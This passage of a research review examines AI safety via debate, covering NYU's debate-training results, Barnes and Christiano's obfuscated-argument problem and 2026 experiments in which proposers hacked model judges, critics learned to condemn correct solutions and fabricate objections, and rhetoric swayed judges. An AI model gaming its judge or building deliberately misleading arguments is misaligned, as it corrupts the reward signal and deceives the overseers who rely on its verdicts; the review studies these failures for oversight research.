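The team's preliminary work, by contrast, had found no clear advantage for debate over double consultancy. It used only one-turn debates, with 16 debaters built from versions of two older open models, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B. Their skill varied with the underlying model, the SFT data, best-of-N sampling and, in one version, DPO. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill, but it rose almost identically in double consultancy, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.38). The team concluded that any benefit of debate training would probably appear only in longer debates or with more capable models.

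The preliminary and final experiments may have reached different results because the debaters' skill came from different sources. In the preliminary work, most of the variation in skill came from better base models, better data or more samples, which could improve a speech in either format. In the final experiment, it came entirely from training against the judge, where the two objectives should diverge. But the experiments also used different models and training data, so this explanation is only plausible. Longer debates do not explain the difference, since the final experiment found the benefit in one-turn debates too.

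### How far the result reaches

Arnesen and colleagues' results are limited evidence that debate and consultancy affect judge accuracy differently. They found a significant upward trend for debate and no significant trend for consultancy, but they report only separate tests, not the direct comparison of slopes needed to show a difference. The lack of a significant consultancy trend also doesn't show that the trend is zero. In the one-turn experiments, judge accuracy rose with consultant skill in single and ensembled consultancy, though the data were too noisy for the rise to be significant (p > 0.15). Each trend also comes from checkpoints of one training run, and a second run could have turned out differently.

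The experiment covers one dataset, which tests reading comprehension. Arnesen and colleagues note that Kenton and colleagues had found debate most helpful on this kind of task. Arnesen's team also cites preliminary evidence that GPT-3.5 can judge debates between GPT-4-level models on general-knowledge questions, so debate may also help when no text is hidden from the judge.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* quotes Irving asking, about experiments like these, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In this experiment, the debaters' advantage is access to the story, and the judge is the better reasoner. After a debate, the judge picks the correct answer 77% of the time, while the SFT debater picks it only 66% of the time, even with the full story. Scalable oversight, however, is meant for cases where the supervisor is the weaker reasoner.

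*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over consultancy on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. The NYU findings are consistent with this, because the clearest change in the debaters was that they quoted more. It would have been useful to also test judges who saw the debaters' quotations without their arguments, since model judges did better under that condition in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

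It is also unclear whether the result would hold with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. Nobody had trained these debaters to win and there was no hidden text, so this does not contradict the NYU result, but it shows that the effect of a debate can depend heavily on the judge.

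### Obfuscated arguments

Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger debaters might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people, many of them about physics. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that some step was probably wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a correct long argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two situations apart.

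Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors lie, and finding them is the hard problem. The method used in the prime-counting debate described earlier depended on Bob always being able to tell which half of Alice's count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA case would make debate fail, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form, but they found no similar way to recognize dishonest arguments in the physics debates.

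Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After enough steps, the debater has either reached something true or made enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion. They concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, or that stay correct unless they contain many errors.

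The NYU experiment was unlikely to run into this problem. The debaters gave two short speeches each about a story that both had read, and an honest debater could often expose a false claim by quoting a single line. There is also no sign that Llama-3-8B could build a long deceptive argument. Its failure to do so is weak evidence about what a much stronger model would learn from the same reward.

### Better verdicts and more truthful models

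In a talk in October 2024, Michael said that experiments like this one had made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the goal is to make the model more accurate. The NYU debaters argued for assigned answers, so training never rewarded them for choosing the right one. Arnesen and colleagues report how often the SFT debater chose the correct side, but not how often the fully trained debater did.

An audience member asked whether training models to win debates would also make them manipulative. Michael replied that the opposing debater would have to point out the manipulation, and that judges could refuse to accept arguments made in bad faith. The first safeguard depends on refutation, which had no measurable effect in the NYU experiment. Michael also doubted that truthful models would be enough for alignment, because a judge may know what a user asked for without knowing what the user wanted.

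To turn better verdicts into better answers, a developer would have to let the model propose its own answers and reward the ones that hold up in debate. Michael expected this to need about as much investment as companies already put into RLHF. When a model proposes its own answers, both may be wrong, a problem that assigned answers avoid. Researchers have done little work on how a judge should choose between two wrong answers so that training still moves the model towards the truth.

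## Debate training with stronger models in 2026

In 2026, researchers began to train debaters in the way Michael had described, with a model that proposes its own answers. In most of the new designs, a proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic attacks it, and a judge decides whether it is correct. The judge reads the whole problem and both texts, so the debaters can help only by being better at the task than the judge.

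The NYU design assigned sides, which forced one debater to lie. The new design has a proposer, so researchers can measure how often the trained model's own answer is correct, but it still forces some lying. In the training experiments, the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, so if the solution is correct, the critic can win only by misleading the judge.

### A critic against reward hacking

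The largest of these experiments comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) compared three sources of reward for the same model. The first was reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer against the correct one. The second was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model judges the answer. The third, their version of debate, was RLAIF with a critic.

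RLVR works only where a program can recognise a correct answer. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that most tasks have elements no program can check, such as whether code is easy to maintain. Human judges are too slow for tasks where one attempt can take millions of tokens. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect developers to use current models as judges when training the next generation.

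The experiment imitated that situation by training a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a smaller, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. In the two RLAIF conditions, the team used the true answers only to measure the results.

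One model played both proposer and critic, with different prompts and a private space for reasoning. The judge gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six accepted the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. To train a turn, the team sampled several versions of it and compared their rewards, much as in NYU's branching rollouts. Unlike the NYU debaters, this model generated new debates throughout training, so its play in each role could adapt to changes in the other.

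To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects and FP the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Plain accuracy can be high even when the judge is failing. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything is right about 75% of the time, but its verdicts carry almost no information about which solutions are correct.

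With the judge alone, the proposer's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell. Answer accuracy peaked early and then declined. The proposer had learned to write text that swayed the judge without solving the problem. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and answer accuracy levelled off near its peak.

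Peak answer accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with true answers as the reward (RLVR). Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and RLVR. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak than the judge alone at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled four debate runs with different word limits and prompts, and three runs with the judge alone, but had only one RLVR run.

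The peaks probably understate how useful debate would be in practice. A developer needs true answers to find a peak, and a developer who had them would not need a judge. Without them, the developer would not know when to stop training, and would probably go well past the best point when using the judge alone.

However, the proposer trained more slowly under debate than in the other condition. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower training may explain some of the judge's lasting reliability, but probably not all of it. When the team matched proposers and critics from different points in the run, neither role clearly improved after about 40% of the training steps, so the proposer seems to have levelled off with the judge's reliability largely intact.

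The team also tried showing the judge two independent solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. The proposer hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. This complicates one explanation of the NYU result, that superficial tactics work less well when the judge can compare two speeches. The difference may be that NYU's debaters always defended different answers, one of them correct. Two independent solutions can both be right or both wrong, and then the judge has little to compare except presentation.

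### Critics that hack the judge

Debate worked in this experiment only with a word limit on the critic. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that answer accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restricts the players. However, a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

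Asking the critic to be honest did not help. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest possible attack. More encouragingly, training also overrode the team's instruction to the proposer to give wrong answers, and answer accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This is a fairly mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a habit the model has learned.

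Brown-Cohen and Kenton do not consider a dishonest critic a problem in itself. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic's job is to make bad solutions lose. They compare it to a defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. But they admit that the critics fell short of this, mixing real objections with a lot of emphatic language that had nothing to do with the mathematics.

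Another team, whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, saw more of this in a smaller experiment in 2026. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Answer accuracy rose to a level between those reached with a lone consultant and with RLVR. Meanwhile, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

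These results come from one random seed, and the team put more work into the debate prompts than into the consultancy prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems, which they think is why the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Part of the rise in answer accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to reason within that limit.

Answers can improve even while the judge gets worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, explains that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and a harsh critic has led the judge to accept only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right just 35% of the time, but a correct solution earns four times as much reward as a wrong one on average, so training still favours correct solutions.

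Judge accuracy, the NYU team's main measure, is therefore an imperfect guide to whether debate training would produce better answers. A proposer can improve even when most of the judge's verdicts are wrong, as long as the judge still ranks good solutions above bad ones. But that ranking is fragile. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, correct and wrong solutions earn the same reward and the proposer learns nothing.

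Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could do better if its reward depended on the true answers. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as correct or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic's ability to tell correct solutions from wrong ones was evidently not the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to give a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its verdict.

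### Whether the critic needs training

The 2018 proposal relies on self-play. Without training any weights, Arcadia Alignment tested how much this matters. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 difficult questions, which covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. Claude also wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model scored every combination.

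They then simulated training by best-of-n selection, which Khan and colleagues had used in 2024 to make debaters more persuasive. If the 50 solutions are ranked by score, with the best at rank 50, the chance that best-of-n picks the solution at rank r is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above r, and the second is the chance that they all rank below it. With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance of being selected. With n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance and a middling one about 0.03%. With the ranking reversed, the same formula favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. Researchers can therefore strengthen the proposer and the critic separately.

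When Arcadia Alignment selected solutions using the judge alone, answer accuracy on the programming questions fell as selection became stronger, a sign of judge hacking. Adding an ordinary critic generally raised accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain. A researcher later commented under the results that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the harshest one made little difference in most settings.

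Stronger critics helped on half of the ten programming questions, because they were better at finding an input on which the program failed. On one question even the strongest critic could not find such an input, and selecting for persuasive critiques made the answers worse. Sonnet 4.6 ran with its reasoning mode off to save money, which probably made failing inputs harder to find.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In their preliminary runs, training the proposer against a frozen critic did no better than training it with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. They give no figures for these runs, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the result.

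The two results may be compatible, because best-of-n selection is much weaker than training. It works on one question at a time, so unlike training, it can't reward a trick that fools the judge on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that such tricks transfer easily. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from true answers, probably because a judge has similar weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

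A proposer in training also has thousands of chances to learn what a frozen critic misses. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually exploit its flaws, and a frozen critic with a frozen judge is such a source. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that training the critic may start to help only once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained critic.

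### What replies add

The NYU team found no benefit from letting debaters answer each other. The 2026 experiments suggest that the benefit depends on which reply is added. A critique is itself a reply, because the critic reads the solution before writing, and in several of these experiments adding the critique helps much more than adding further replies.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* separates the two most clearly, though it involved no training. The researchers paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings, the judge was better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones after a debate than after hearing a lone consultant who chose its own answer, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong solutions. The whole gain in those three pairings came from the critic's first statement rather than later rebuttals.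 Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and debate then helped in five of eight pairings.

The critic in this design could agree with the proposer, and a commenter on the post objected that this is closer to helping a grader than to adversarial debate. The finding on rebuttals may not hold for critics rewarded for winning. It also does not show that rebuttals are useless in training, where having to defend a solution might lead the proposer to write a better one.

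Kenton and colleagues did find a case where an extra turn, a rebuttal from the proposer, helped during training. It brought no advantage with the usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. This judge became unreliable sooner, but a rebuttal slowed the decline, and answer accuracy came close to that with the usual judge and no rebuttal. In the transcripts, however, the critic often made things up, and the proposer answered with more aggressive language of its own.

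In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, rebuttals raised answer accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Whether rebuttals help can't depend only on the judge's weakness, since NYU's judge could not check the story for itself and still gained nothing from them. The more likely reason for the NYU result is that Llama-3-8B rarely wrote a real rebuttal. A critic that can find the input that breaks a program is at least evidence that stronger models can refute a claim.

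### Which judges benefit

NYU's judge was much more capable than its debaters, which may have limited how far they could exploit it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied such exploitation without debate, by training small models on school mathematics with a language model judge as the only source of reward. The models fooled even judges several times their size. In one case, the share of answers accepted by a judge six times larger than the model rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

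Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. Wang's results instead suggest that it depends on the judge's own quality. Better judges were fooled less severely, and in two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled sooner. Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to fully separate the two explanations. If the judge's quality is what matters, using GPT-4-Turbo may have made the NYU debaters' training safer than using a weaker judge, but its advantage over Llama-3-8B did not guarantee that the training was safe.

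A judge also has to make good use of what the critic tells it. In the two original pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Even a stronger judge relied heavily on its critic. For one of the Qwen pairings, Elasky and colleagues report a judge recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop must come from problem difficulty, since critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but a critic trained to win would easily mislead a judge this dependent on it.

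The gain from debate that Carro and colleagues found for human judges needs careful interpretation. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which is partly why accuracy in the debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Judges who heard a lone consultant did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but they started ten points higher and so had less to correct.

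Small model judges could do much worse after a debate. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy dropped from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, so the arguments seem to have strengthened the belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. NYU's judge knew nothing about the stories beforehand, so the NYU experiment could not show whether debate helps a model judge that starts with a false belief.

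*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which slanted rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. The experiment included only debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one model judge, so the figure doesn't describe debates in general. But training a debater to win selects in a similar way, because it rewards whatever sways the judge.
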